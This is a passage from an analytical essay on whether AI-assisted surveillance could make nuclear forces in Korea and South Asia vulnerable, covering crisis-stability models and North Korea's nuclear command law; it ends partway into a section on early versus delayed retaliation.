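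AI's faster processing helps only if the original observation is recent and correct. On the first day of the war, a strike on a girls' school in the city of Minab killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. O'Connor notes that the Pentagon has not released its findings, but that media reports blamed old intelligence, ignored warnings and excessive reliance on AI. Outdated information is a greater problem with mobile launchers because, unlike a school, they move, and information about them can go out of date in minutes.

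### South Korea's plans

Kill Chain is South Korea's plan for destroying North Korean missiles before they launch. It is part of a three-part strategy that also includes missile defence and retaliation against North Korea's leadership. Choi (2026), in *South Korean Military-AI Integration*, describes plans to equip Kill Chain with drones, ground robots, and software that identifies and tracks targets and can handle several at once. The aim is to reduce errors and shorten the time needed to decide on a strike.

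Much of this is still in development. AI already analyses surveillance footage from the border, but the AI functions of the command system that South Korea shares with the United States are not due until 2029. The company Hanwha is also aiming for 2029 with a weapon that would use AI to detect targets in flight and then launch attack drones at them. South Korea's 2026 budget for AI in command, intelligence analysis, target identification and autonomous driving is 142.7 billion won, which is four times the previous year's but equivalent to only about 2.4% of the country's defence research budget.

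South Korea also launched five reconnaissance satellites of its own between December 2023 and November 2025 under its 425 Project. One carries optical and infrared cameras, and the other four carry radar. The military expects the five together to observe a given place in North Korea about every two hours. In that time, a launcher moving at 30 km/h could travel 60 km and reach any point in an area of more than 11,000 square kilometres, nearly a tenth of the country. The satellites could help analysts study bases and notice unusual activity, but they could not follow a moving launcher on their own.

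38 North's *North Korea's Nuclear Doctrine* (2026) proposes turning the present system into an AI-driven "kill web". In a conventional kill chain, information passes from sensor to weapon in fixed steps. The proposed web would connect low-orbit satellites, other intelligence sources and swarms of drones, and its software would recognise launchers automatically. The stated goal is to cut the delay between detecting a target and firing at it to nearly zero.

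Such a system would be more threatening in Korea than in most places, because South Korean missiles have a short distance to fly. But even instant processing would not help if no sensor could see the launcher. The proposal also includes no test results or estimate of how many satellites and drones continuous coverage would require. Choi adds that in a heavily networked force, an attack on one important hub could paralyse the whole command system.

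### How launchers can evade an AI-assisted search

Horowitz argues that even after finding where a launcher is at one moment, an attacker would still need time to track and strike the whole force. Near-perfect tracking and communication would solve this problem, but Horowitz thinks assuming them puts too much faith in unproven technology. So many things could go wrong, especially against crews who are trying to hide, that an attacker would probably hesitate. Horowitz makes an exception for a surprise attack in peacetime, when many launchers may be in their garrisons.

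Crews can also adapt to better sensors. MacDonald (2023) argues in *Tracking Mobile Missiles from Space* that existing scholarship implicitly assumes crews will operate their launchers badly, and so greatly underestimates how hard the launchers are to track. Pimpale is much more worried about AI but lists several ways to defeat radar satellites, including covered roads, jamming and decoys. Mountains, which cover most of North Korea, also help because the satellites point their radar sideways and cannot reach into some valleys. Pimpale thinks a defender could put countermeasures in place within a few months.

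Decoys can be effective even if they fool the attacker only briefly. Suppose each of 60 launchers has nine convincing decoys, so the attacker sees 600 possible targets. If it can hit only 300 in the time available, it should expect about 30 real launchers to survive, even if every weapon destroys what it hits. Decoys need vehicles and crews who behave like real missile units, and a small military might struggle to provide hundreds. But each decoy the attacker mistakes for a launcher uses up weapons and time.

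A missile crew could also try to deceive the recognition software. In *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013), Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a network misclassify an image. They knew how their networks worked and could alter the digital image. A crew would have to change the appearance of a real vehicle without knowing what software the enemy used, and the change would have to work from different angles and against different sensors. The experiment shows that recognition software can fail in ways its users do not expect, but it is weak evidence that a crew could reliably cause such a failure.

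Edward Geist, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, argues in *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023) that AI could help states mislead their opponents as well as find their weapons, so better technology might leave commanders less certain about where the enemy's weapons are. On this view, a state can protect its launchers without hiding every one perfectly, if it creates enough false leads that an attacker cannot trust its intelligence about where they are. Small nuclear powers could benefit, but the attacker would also have AI for detecting deception, and there is little public evidence about which side would do better.

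### Why submarines are harder to track

Submarines are harder to find than launchers because radio waves and most light fade quickly in seawater. Searchers rely mainly on sound. Passive sonar uses underwater microphones to listen for a submarine, and AI can help separate the submarine's faint noise from the background. But a more sensitive microphone also picks up more of the ocean's own noise.

In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Sanchez (2026) examined the main technologies that people expect to expose missile submarines, including quantum sensors, satellites and improved acoustics. Only AI processing of passive sonar offered a real improvement in detection, which Sanchez expects to be gradual. A serious threat to missile submarines is therefore highly unlikely in the coming decades. Stefanick (2025) similarly concluded that new technologies are more likely to protect these submarines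 than to threaten them over long periods.

Physics limits the range at which magnetic detectors can find submarines. A submarine's steel hull disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, but the disturbance weakens with the cube of distance, so doubling a detector's range requires eight times the sensitivity. Pimpale cites a Chinese detector from 2017 that could reportedly sense a submarine from 6 km away. Each such detector would cover about 113 square kilometres, so covering the Bay of Bengal, where Indian submarines can patrol, would take about 20,000 of them, even with no overlap.

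Underwater drones could follow a submarine after another sensor had found it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* suggests that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of them. It also acknowledges that sending data from deep water in real time remains a distant prospect, so a drone might have to surface to report. Horowitz adds that small drones have little room for batteries and sensors. Watching even the narrow passages that some submarines must use would take a great many sensors, along with advances in batteries and electronics that AI alone would not provide.

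Some submarines can be tracked despite these limits. Pimpale quotes a commander of the US Pacific Fleet in the mid-1980s who said that his forces knew where the Soviet missile submarines were and had attack submarines following those at sea. The United States could do this without being able to detect submarines everywhere in the ocean. It placed microphones in narrow passages, tapped communications and followed submarines that were easier to hear than modern ones.

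India's small fleet could face a similar problem, because an opponent might wait near the fleet's base and follow the one or two missile submarines that go to sea. China would have to do this far from home, in waters where India's navy is strongest. Sanchez's reassuring judgement is about submarine forces that are already survivable, but India's is only beginning its patrols. Pakistan has no operational missile submarines.

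### Whether a large AI lead could remove several limits at once

Most sceptics consider one technology at a time, but Pimpale argues that far more capable AI could change the outcome by making many military projects cheaper at once. A state with a large lead in AI could build radar satellites, underwater drones, interceptors and more accurate warheads together, while its opponent still paid the old prices. If an interceptor costs $10 million and a missile costs $1 million, the defender cannot keep up with the attacker, but it gains the advantage if the interceptor's price falls to $100,000.

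Combining these systems would reduce the need for any one of them to be perfect. An attacker with a 95% chance of destroying each of 60 single-missile launchers would have only about a 5% chance of destroying them all. Interceptors that stopped 90% of the surviving missiles would raise the chance that none gets through to about 74%. Pimpale thinks a leading state could build a surveillance network for submarines in two to four years and an effective defence against a weakened retaliation in three to five. A new submarine design would take at least five to seven years, even with AI, so a state that relied on submarines might be unable to respond in time.

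The argument depends on a very large fall in costs. Pimpale cites the accounts of two American launch companies, which spend 28–48% of their money on research and another 21–22% on administration. If AI eliminated all of that spending, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. The tenfold reduction that Pimpale expects would also require much cheaper components and manufacturing. Pimpale gives some reasons to expect this, such as that an instrument that helps a satellite determine its orientation can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. But Pimpale identifies mass production as a central uncertainty, because factories depend on practical knowledge that nobody has written down.

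AI is advancing faster than Pimpale assumed. Pimpale expected it to complete software tasks lasting several days in the early 2030s. In November 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" that public models could complete half of tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The necessary equipment may therefore become easier to design much sooner than it becomes easier to manufacture and launch.

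The disagreement over submarines is mainly about physics. Pimpale hopes that satellites could detect the wakes of submarines or measure their depth with lasers, while Sanchez considered space-based sensors and found no real improvement in detection. Cheaper satellites would not help if the signals were too weak or blocked by cloud. More capable AI might discover a better method, but nobody can estimate that method's cost or effectiveness before knowing what it is.

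*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* accepts that AI could transform military technology but argues that finding and destroying weapons is unlikely to be enough to defeat nuclear deterrence. The attacker would have to hit everything at nearly the same time, and defenders could buy camouflage and decoys cheaply. Defenders would also see the attacker's large defensive projects under construction and have years to respond. By Pimpale's own timetable, a state that recognised the danger could protect its launchers with covers and decoys faster than an opponent could build new satellites. But the covers could confine the launchers to an expensive network of protected roads that an attacker could bombard.

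Missile defence faces a further problem because satellites in low orbit constantly move around the Earth, so only a small fraction are close enough to stop a missile at any moment. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* estimates that reliably destroying one North Korean Hwasong-18 would take more than 1,600 space-based interceptors. At that ratio, the 100,000 interceptors that Pimpale envisages could stop about 62 such missiles fired together from the same area, which is close to the number of warheads North Korea has assembled. But many of North Korea's missiles are short-range weapons aimed at South Korea. Their engines burn out sooner and at lower altitude, which leaves space-based interceptors much less time to reach them.

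The same article concludes that China could probably adapt quickly enough to preserve its deterrent, but that small nuclear powers would be significantly more vulnerable to a disarming strike. They have fewer warheads, less varied forces and no comparable AI industry. The danger is serious for North Korea and Pakistan, which could not match an American or Chinese military build-up. They could still dig tunnels and build decoys without advanced AI, and American intelligence assessments suggest that tunnels helped Iran keep most of its launchers through weeks of AI-assisted bombing.

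## When vulnerability creates pressure to fire first

A government that fears losing its nuclear weapons has a reason to fire them early, but firing them invites the attack it fears. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, defines crisis stability as a situation in which neither side has, or believes it has, an incentive to use nuclear weapons first out of fear that the other is about to do so. This definition of instability therefore excludes a leader who fires a nuclear weapon to stop an invasion without fearing a first strike. *Crisis Stability in the Twenty-First Century* uses a broader definition that includes any incentive to escalate, but the narrower one makes it easier to isolate the effect of vulnerable forces. Acton adds that conventional weapons belong in the analysis if they could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces, so the attack that North Korea fears need not be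 nuclear.

Schelling (1980) illustrated the danger in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, with a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. The burglar may only want to leave, and the householder may be glad to let him. But each may shoot because the other might, and each knows that the other is thinking the same way. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It depends on an advantage in shooting first. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by hurrying. Nuclear forces that can survive a first strike reduce the pressure to fire first in the same way.

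### When striking first would pay

Suppose a leader assigns a loss of zero to peace, F to striking first, and W to being struck first, where F includes the retaliation that would follow. If the leader believes that the chance of being attacked is p, the average loss from waiting is p × W. Striking first has a lower average loss only if p is greater than F/W. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, derived a more general form of this threshold and called it the "critical risk".

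If F = 95 and W = 100, firing first makes sense only if the leader is more than 95% sure that an attack is coming. Critics therefore doubt the phrase "use it or lose it", which suggests that a state about to lose its weapons will naturally fire them. Losing the weapons would be a disaster for North Korea's government, but firing them at the United States or South Korea would probably destroy that government anyway. Striking first would save it only 5 of the 100 units. If F equaled W, striking first would gain nothing even if an attack were certain.

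The threshold is much lower if the leader expects limited nuclear use to halt the war. Acton thinks a state that fears a nuclear attack is much more likely to try this than to attempt a large disarming strike. In a war with the United States, only Russia comes close to being able to carry out such a strike. A North Korean leader might instead fire one weapon at a port and hope the allies would stop. Suppose this has an even chance of ending the war with no further loss, and otherwise leads to the full loss of 100. Then F = 50 and the threshold is 50%. On these assumptions the threshold equals the chance that limited use fails, so it depends heavily on how easily the leader thinks the enemy can be frightened.

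Waiting may also lead to an outcome worse than peace. Ellsberg notes that losses in a limited war or an uprising at home would make waiting less attractive. If the state loses C by waiting even when no attack comes, the threshold becomes (F − C)/(W − C).

| What the leader expects | C | F | W | Belief in attack needed before striking first pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruin almost as complete after striking first | 0 | 95 | 100 | Over 95% |
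| An even chance that limited use halts the war | 0 | 50 | 100 | Over 50% |
| Serious losses in a conventional war | 60 | 95 | 100 | Over 88% |
| Near-total defeat in a conventional war | 90 | 95 | 100 | Over 50% |
| A conventional attack less costly than nuclear war | 0 | 95 | 60 | Striking first never pays |

A leader facing near-total conventional defeat has the same 50% threshold as one who trusts in limited use, even though nuclear war would be as bad as before. In the last row, absorbing a conventional attack on the missile bases is better for the leader than starting a nuclear war. But a leader who expected to lose power and perhaps be killed after losing the missiles might put W close to 100, even if few civilians died. Outsiders cannot measure how bad a leader would consider each outcome, and the leader may never have thought about them in this way.

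### How one side's fear feeds the other's

Schelling asked whether two calculating governments could frighten each other into a war that neither wanted. In one model, each player has some chance of attacking irrationally or by accident, and both players know these chances. Peace is worth 1 to each player, a successful surprise attack 0.5, being surprised −0.5, and a simultaneous attack 0. If both chances are below 50%, each player does better by waiting, and their fear of each other adds nothing to the risk of war. If either chance is above 50%, both players attack. For example, if one player's chance is 80% and the other's is 20%, the second attacks to avoid being surprised, and the first, expecting this, attacks too.

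Schelling found a gradual spiral only after changing how the players respond. One source of the spiral is nervous people, who each become more likely to shoot as the other looks more frightened. Imperfect warning systems have a similar effect even when governments are calm. If a government demands strong evidence before concluding that an attack has begun, it may miss a real one, but accepting weaker evidence makes it more likely to respond to a false alarm. Accepting weaker evidence makes more sense as an attack seems more likely. That raises the chance of a mistaken launch, which gives the opponent a reason to lower its own standard of evidence.

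Suppose each side begins a crisis with a 5% chance of attacking by mistake, then adds half of the chance it sees that the other side will attack. Both chances settle at 10%. If each side adds nine-tenths, they settle at 50%. If each adds the whole of the other's chance, both keep rising until someone attacks. The increase is much smaller if only one side reacts strongly. If North Korea adds nine-tenths of the American chance but the United States adds only two-tenths of North Korea's, the chances settle at about 12% for North Korea and 7% for the United States. Restraint by the stronger side therefore makes an attack by the weaker side less likely.

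Both sides would be safer if they agreed to require better evidence of an attack before firing. Schelling explains that such an agreement would be hard to enforce because inspectors can count radars but cannot see how long a government will wait for confirmation after an alarm. He suggests that the richer side might pay to improve the other's warning system, since a false alarm there would endanger both.

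### The argument from AI to pre-emption

Pre-emption means striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, describes how AI could encourage it. The argument has four premises:

1. AI makes the weaker state's nuclear forces findable.
2. The weaker state believes this.
3. It expects an attack.
4. It thinks early use is better than waiting.

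In support of the first premise, Bracken (2026) argues in *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* that AI now makes it possible to reliably track targets that survive by moving, which nobody could do until recently. It does this by combining data from space sensors, drones, hacked phones and other sources. Bracken compares this to a car insurer's phone app, which can learn a customer's driving habits well enough to tell when someone else is driving. But the customer installs the app willingly, while a missile crew tries to avoid leaving any trace. Iran also kept most of its launchers through weeks of AI-assisted bombing, which counts against Bracken's claim, although North Korea has less room to hide. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* adds that defenders could feed false data to an attacker's sensors or corrupt the data used to train the attacker's software.

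A government acts on what it believes, so it can feel pressure to fire first even if its nuclear forces are not actually vulnerable. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that the mere impression that an adversary can locate these forces could undermine deterrence. As states moved closer to hair-trigger alert, they would have to take increasingly ambiguous signs of attack seriously. But a government may not form that impression. Kim Jong Un may be reassured by Iran's surviving launchers or alarmed by American strikes on buried sites, and outsiders do not know which.

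Vulnerability alone does not establish the third premise, because an opponent that could attack may not want to. Sethi argues that no attacker can be certain of completely disarming a nuclear-armed rival, and that this uncertainty preserves the basis of deterrence. A weak state that trusts its enemy to reason this way has little cause to expect an attack, even if most of its launchers are visible. Acton describes a related criticism from Stephen Prowse and Albert Wohlstetter, who in 1988 rejected the idea that states attack mainly because they misunderstand each other's intentions. Acton agrees that political disputes are the main cause of wars, but argues that fear of a first strike can make a severe crisis worse, whatever started it. The third premise is therefore weak in peacetime but much stronger once fighting has begun. Precise conventional weapons strengthen it further, because an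 attacker might expect its victim to hesitate to answer a conventional strike with nuclear weapons.

The fourth premise is the most doubtful in general. *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age* (Powell, 1989) models crises as games and identifies four conditions under which they remain completely stable even though striking first has advantages. It concludes that analysts had focused too narrowly on those advantages, which are only one of several factors. *Stability and the lack of control* (Powell, 2009) considers games with more than two nuclear powers. With M powers, a crisis in these games is completely stable as long as the believed chance of war needed to justify a first strike is above (M − 1)/M, which is one half for two powers and two-thirds for three.

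With two powers, the intuition is roughly that their chances of being the one to fire first cannot add up to more than 100%. If both sides judge the odds correctly, at least one must put the other's chance at 50% or lower. If that side's threshold for striking is above 50%, it holds its fire. Its opponent can work this out, and so has no attack to pre-empt.

If F/W serves as Powell's threshold, a value of 95% meets the condition with two or three powers, while 50% falls just short even with two. States could still avoid war when the condition isn't met, because it is sufficient for stability but may not be necessary. Powell's result is a good reason to doubt that vulnerability alone would make a rational state fire first. It is less reassuring if North Korea's leader misjudges the odds, believes limited nuclear use would end a war, or expects to lose everything by waiting.

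### The dispute over conventional counterforce in Korea

South Korea plans to destroy North Korean missiles before they launch so that fewer reach their targets. If North Korea fired 60 missiles and interceptors stopped half, 30 would arrive. If South Korea first destroyed 20 on the ground, interceptors would stop half of the remaining 40, and 20 would arrive. 38 North favours this "deterrence by denial", which means convincing North Korea that a nuclear attack would fail as well as threatening to punish it afterwards. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, and American strategic forces based in the United States would take time to arrive. North Korea has rehearsed nuclear strikes on South Korean airbases, ports and command posts. If it decided to use its weapons whatever its opponents did, South Korean restraint would not save lives.

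Supporters also expect counterforce to discourage smaller attacks. Trager (2024), in *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict*, describes the "stability-instability paradox", in which rivals with secure nuclear forces feel safer about fighting conventional wars. According to *38 North*, North Korea could use its arsenal as a shield for border incursions, violations of the disputed sea boundary and cyber operations. If so, making the arsenal less secure should make North Korea more cautious. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, found that missile defence similarly made a weak nuclear state more likely to back down in a crisis, though the effect was modest unless the defences were very good.

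Ian Bowers and Henrik Stålhane Hiim, who have studied South Korea's strategy, warn that it could make North Korea quicker to fire. In 1960, Ellsberg identified a similar problem in a proposal to place American missiles at fixed, poorly protected sites in Europe. The Soviet Union could easily have destroyed them in a surprise attack, so they would have added little to American retaliation. But they would have made an American first strike more effective and waiting more dangerous for the Soviet Union. Each side would then have had reason to strike first even when it was less certain that the other was about to attack. South Korea's missiles may be better protected than the ones proposed for Europe, but they too are most useful against launchers that have not yet fired.

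Counterforce can move North Korea's threshold, F/W, in either direction. Suppose its leader puts the cost of limited nuclear use (F) at 50. If he expected enough launchers to survive a first strike to bargain with, the cost of being struck first (W) might be 70, and the threshold would be 71%. If he expected to lose them all, W might rise to 100, and the threshold would fall to 50%. But the same allied weapons might convince him that limited use would fail, because the allies could destroy his remaining missiles before he fired again. If that raised F to 80, the threshold would rise to 80%. Counterforce therefore lowers the threshold only if it raises W by a larger proportion than F.

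Any restraint on border incursions would matter mainly in peacetime, when North Korea has little reason to expect a disarming attack. The danger that North Korea will fire first is greatest after fighting begins, when such an attack seems much more likely and South Korea needs to destroy missiles before they are launched. An imperfect system could be particularly dangerous then, because it might frighten North Korea into firing while leaving it with dozens of missiles. The case for counterforce is therefore stronger for limiting damage once a war has become nuclear than for keeping a conventional war from becoming nuclear.

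### Dispersal, higher alert and larger arsenals

No state has used nuclear weapons because it feared an imminent nuclear attack. States that feared one have instead moved their forces, raised their alert levels or built more weapons. This history is reassuring, but it includes few severe crises, and governments have planned for pre-emption. According to Acton, Soviet war plans in the 1960s relied entirely on striking before an expected American attack.

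Raising the alert level takes hours or days. In October 1969, during a border conflict with the Soviet Union, China's defence minister, Lin Biao, put Chinese nuclear forces on alert because he feared an imminent Soviet nuclear attack. In August 1978, the United States raised the alert level at five bomber bases and dispersed aircraft from them after two Soviet missile submarines came unusually close to the American east coast. Neither episode led to war. North Korea could raise its alert level by sending launchers out of their garrisons, and Pakistan or India could do so by fitting warheads to missiles.

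These steps protect the weapons but can make the crisis more dangerous. An opponent cannot easily tell whether launchers are leaving their garrisons to survive an attack or to begin one. It may also see their departure as its last chance to strike while most of them are still in known places. Acton warns that dispersal makes accidental or unauthorised launch more likely, especially if leaders pre-delegate the authority to fire. A state could avoid a sudden change during a crisis by keeping its weapons on high alert all the time, but it would then risk a mistaken launch every day.

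Over months, a government can move existing weapons to better positions. In early 1962, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis the previous summer. Acton believes this helped persuade Khrushchev to send missiles to Cuba. The deployment, meant to correct a Soviet weakness, led to one of the most dangerous crises of the Cold War.

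Larger arsenals take years to build. Acton defines arms race stability as the absence of incentives to enlarge or improve a nuclear force for fear that an opponent would gain by using nuclear weapons first in a crisis. The Carnegie Endowment's *Do Unto Others* (2013) proposed that the United States rule out disarming first strikes against Russia and China. It argued that such strikes were not feasible, and that if they even appeared feasible, both countries would be driven to respond in ways that made the United States less secure. Sethi cites Russia's Poseidon, which is meant to evade American defences, as an example of such a response.

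A build-up can nevertheless make a first strike less tempting, because an attacker needs a greater numerical advantage against a larger force. Schelling imagined a state that needs at least 100 of its missiles to survive an attack, and an enemy whose missiles each have a 50% chance of destroying one. If the state has 200 missiles, the enemy needs slightly more than 200 to leave fewer than 100. The enemy needs more than 800 if the state has 400, and more than 2,400 if it has 800.

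North Korea may fairly quickly be able to build enough weapons to make its nuclear force harder to wipe out. *38 North* estimates that the country can produce enough fissile material for 7 to 18 more weapons a year, which would double a force of 60 in roughly three to nine years. If each weapon had its own launcher, and an attacker had an independent 95% chance of destroying each one, doubling the force would reduce the chance of destroying all of it from 5% to 0.2%. North Korea would then have less reason to fire early for fear of losing everything. But the expected number of surviving launchers would rise from three to six, so an allied government that attacked anyway could face twice as many nuclear missiles in return.

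## North Korea's nuclear doctrine and command

North Korea adopted its current nuclear forces law on 8 September 2022, replacing one from 2013. The law gives the arsenal two missions: to deter an attack and, if that fails, to repel the attackers and win the war. CSIS's *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons* sets out five conditions under which the law allows nuclear use:

- An enemy has attacked with nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, or is about to.
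- An enemy has struck the leadership or the nuclear command body, with nuclear or conventional weapons, or is about to.
- An enemy has carried out a lethal military attack on important strategic targets, or is about to.
- Nuclear use is operationally unavoidable to stop a war from expanding and to seize the initiative.
- A catastrophic crisis threatens the existence of the state and the safety of its people.

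Three of these conditions let Kim Jong Un fire first if he expects an attack. The expected attack can be conventional if its target is the leadership, the nuclear command body or important strategic targets. South Korean preparations for a Kill Chain strike could therefore meet the law's conditions before any missile landed. The condition about seizing the initiative is broader because it could apply in a conventional war even if nobody has threatened the nuclear force.

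Davenport (2022), in *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*, considers the law's wording broad enough to allow a pre-emptive strike or nuclear use against a state without nuclear weapons. Davenport also doubts that the law would restrain the government if circumstances changed, because the legislature that passed it is largely symbolic. The law is better evidence of what North Korea wants its enemies to believe than of what Kim would do in a war.

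### Who can give the order

Article 3 of the law gives Kim sole command as head of the State Affairs Commission, the state's highest policy body. A nuclear command organisation, whose members he appoints, helps him make and carry out decisions about nuclear weapons. If an enemy attack endangers the command system, "a nuclear strike shall be launched automatically and immediately" under a plan the leadership has prepared in advance.

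Analysts disagree about whether a person or a machine would send that order. In APLN's *The Nuclear Force Policy Law*, Lee Sangkyu of the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses compares the arrangement to Perimeter, a Russian system for sending launch orders to surviving missiles after an attack has disabled the leadership. Lee thinks North Korea will probably try to build something similar in the long term. In 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022), the American defence researchers Shane Smith and Paul Bernstein infer from the command organisation's role that people would still be involved. They take "automatically" to mean that surviving officials would not reconsider a prepared order to fire the available weapons from chosen sites at assigned targets.

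The constitution now covers nuclear command too. Parliament last amended it on 23 March 2026, South Korea's government released a copy in May, and North Korea posted the full text on an official website in November (Reddy, 2026, *North Korea posts text of revised constitution, confirming Kim's expanded powers*). *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) compares the new Article 89 with the equivalent article from 2023, which gave Kim command of all the armed forces without mentioning nuclear weapons. Article 89 gives him command of the nuclear forces specifically and allows him to delegate the authority to use them to the nuclear command organisation.

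The Institute's commentary uses "should" delegate, but its own translation of the article uses "may". The Russian state news agency Sputnik also uses "may" when describing the official text in its Chinese-language report *朝鲜首次公布新宪法，承认存在朝韩两个国家* (2026). The word "may" leaves Kim free never to delegate his authority.

Article 89 uses "delegate" in its everyday sense, which could cover delegation in the strict sense, pre-delegation, or making the organisation Kim's successor in nuclear matters. The article does not specify which, or when Kim could do it.

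### The forces Kim would have to command

North Korea protects its nuclear weapons mainly by moving and hiding them, which its newer solid-fuelled long-range missiles make easier. *North Korea drops new constitution* (Cole, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the country tested an intermediate-range missile linked to its hypersonic weapons programme and, nine days later, an upgrade to a short-range ballistic missile system.

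The Institute for the Study of War warns that mobile units sheltering in remote areas could lose contact with Pyongyang and be unable to join a retaliation.

In February 2026 North Korea presented 50 new wheeled launchers for 600 mm rockets, which are in effect short-range ballistic missiles. The rockets have an estimated range of 380 km, so they could reach most of the peninsula from near the border. Kim claimed that they could carry nuclear warheads and that AI improved their accuracy. The Institute for the Study of War thinks most will carry conventional warheads because North Korea has too little fissile material. Each launcher has five tubes, so arming all 50 with nuclear rockets would take 250 warheads, while 38 North estimates that the whole arsenal is 60 to 100.

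An attacker that cannot tell which launchers are nuclear has to treat them all as nuclear. Suppose ten of the 50 carry nuclear rockets, and South Korea and the United States can destroy 40 before the rest fire. Without knowing which ten are nuclear, they would have only about an 8% chance of destroying all ten. Mixing nuclear and conventional launchers protects North Korea's nuclear weapons as decoys would. It also raises the risk of inadvertent escalation, because any army would want to attack enemy rocket artillery in the first hours of a war.

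Submarines so far do little to protect North Korea's nuclear weapons from a first strike. In their 2022 command study, Smith and Bernstein expected the country's submarines to remain highly vulnerable for the foreseeable future. A submarine must also carry assembled weapons, so Kim could not guard against unauthorised use by storing the warheads separately. Some specialists they interviewed thought he might send submarines to sea at the first sign of a crisis, with orders to fire at chosen targets unless a "no-go" message arrived in time. Under such orders, a radio failure could cause a nuclear launch. Others thought Kim would find this too risky and might prefer to pretend he had working missile submarines.

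North Korea also has little ability to see an attack coming. Lee describes its early warning as weak. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies (NIDS) notes that North Korea would have to track military movements at bases in South Korea, Japan and Guam to pre-empt an attack, and that it was still trying to put reconnaissance satellites into operation. NIDS cites Israel's 1967 attack on Egypt as a rare successful pre-emption, possible because Israel had intelligence that an Egyptian air attack was imminent. The 2022 law allows Kim to fire when an attack is imminent, but he may have no reliable way to tell whether one is.

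### Five ways to pass on the order

*North Korean Nuclear Command and Control* (Smith and Bernstein, 2022), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, describes five ways Kim could try to keep a decapitation strike from disabling the whole force. Smith and Bernstein finished it the month before North Korea passed the nuclear forces law.

The models suit different strategies. In all-or-nothing retaliation, North Korea fires everything it can at once. In controlled retaliation, it makes a few strikes that its enemy can recognise as limited, and threatens larger ones. In nuclear war-fighting, it strikes military targets repeatedly to weaken an invasion, while threatening cities to deter a larger response.

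| Model | How it works | What it protects against | What it costs Kim | Strategy it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic order | Kim sends a prepared order when he fears an imminent attack on himself | A decapitation strike that he sees coming | Little political power, but everything depends on him | All-or-nothing retaliation |
| Devolution | A named successor takes over nuclear command | Kim's death or isolation | He creates a possible rival | Controlled retaliation; also needed for war-fighting |
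| Delegation | Kim decides on nuclear use and commanders choose how to carry it out | Delay or lost contact after his decision | He must trust his commanders and choose the right moment | War-fighting |
| Pre-delegation | Commanders may fire if stated conditions are met | Sudden decapitation or loss of communications | He accepts that others can make the decision, and risks a launch he did not want | War-fighting |
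| Hybrid | Commanders receive authority over some short-range weapons, and Kim keeps the long-range ones | Lost contact with units at the front | He must trust a few elite units | War-fighting |

An automatic launch order fits one-man rule best. To prevent anyone else from using the weapons, a party organisation could hold the warheads while the military held the missiles, and Kim would order them assembled in a crisis. But an enemy could attack the storage sites or watch the convoys, and crews who rarely handled complete weapons would be more likely to make mistakes. The arrangement would also fail if a surprise attack killed Kim before he gave the order. If his enemies are confident that only he can order a launch, they therefore have a reason to strike him early.

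Devolution would remove this weakness and leave someone with the authority to stop a war as well as to continue it. But a successor would need a separate command centre and a good knowledge of the weapons, and officers would need to know in advance whose orders to obey. North Korea could not keep these preparations completely secret for long. To survive, the successor might also decide not to retaliate, and Smith and Bernstein suggest that the United States and South Korea could encourage this by offering a safe way out.

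Adding one successor would only modestly improve the command system's chance of surviving an attack. Suppose an attacker has an 80% chance of killing whoever is at a given command post. If Kim and one successor are at separate posts, and the two attacks succeed or fail independently, the attacker has a 64% chance of killing both. With four people at four posts, the chance of killing all of them falls to 41%. If all four share a bunker, it is still 80%. A longer line of succession would protect the command system better, but it would also give Kim more potential rivals.

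Smith and Bernstein found no clear evidence that North Korea was choosing this model. Most of the specialists they consulted expected any heir to come from Kim's family, probably his sister, Kim Yo Jong. The main candidate from outside the family was Choe Ryong Hae, a senior official. Some observers speculated that he had watched over the arsenal while Kim attended the 2018 summit in Singapore. The party congress dropped Choe from the Central Committee in February 2026, according to the Institute for the Study of War.

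Delegation and pre-delegation depend on Kim's trust in his generals, and he has replaced senior commanders much more often than his father or grandfather did. He may die before handing over authority if he waits too long, but if he hands it over too soon, he may lose the chance to end the crisis on terms that he would survive. Smith and Bernstein also note that delegating authority would suggest that North Korea was about to attack, which might lead the United States and South Korea to strike first.

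The hybrid model would limit these risks to fewer weapons. Front-line artillery units would hold assembled short-range weapons, while long-range missiles stayed under Kim's personal control with their warheads stored separately. Smith and Bernstein saw some signs that North Korea was moving toward this model, because it had begun to call certain missiles "tactical" and announce new duties for front-line units. The 50 rocket launchers presented in 2026 would suit this model, but North Korea has not disclosed who controls any warheads meant for them. If the government collapsed, rival factions could each end up with nuclear weapons.

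Kim could switch between command models as circumstances change. Smith and Bernstein suggest that he might loosen control if he expected a foreign attack and tighten it if he feared a rival at home. Article 89 would allow both, since it lets him keep his authority in peacetime and delegate it in a crisis. The most dangerous changes in command could then happen when his enemies were least able to interpret them.

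### Firing early or waiting

Smith and Bernstein use the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's term "spasm" for retaliation that aims at maximum destruction with little thought for what follows. North Korea could plan to launch such an attack early or late in a war.

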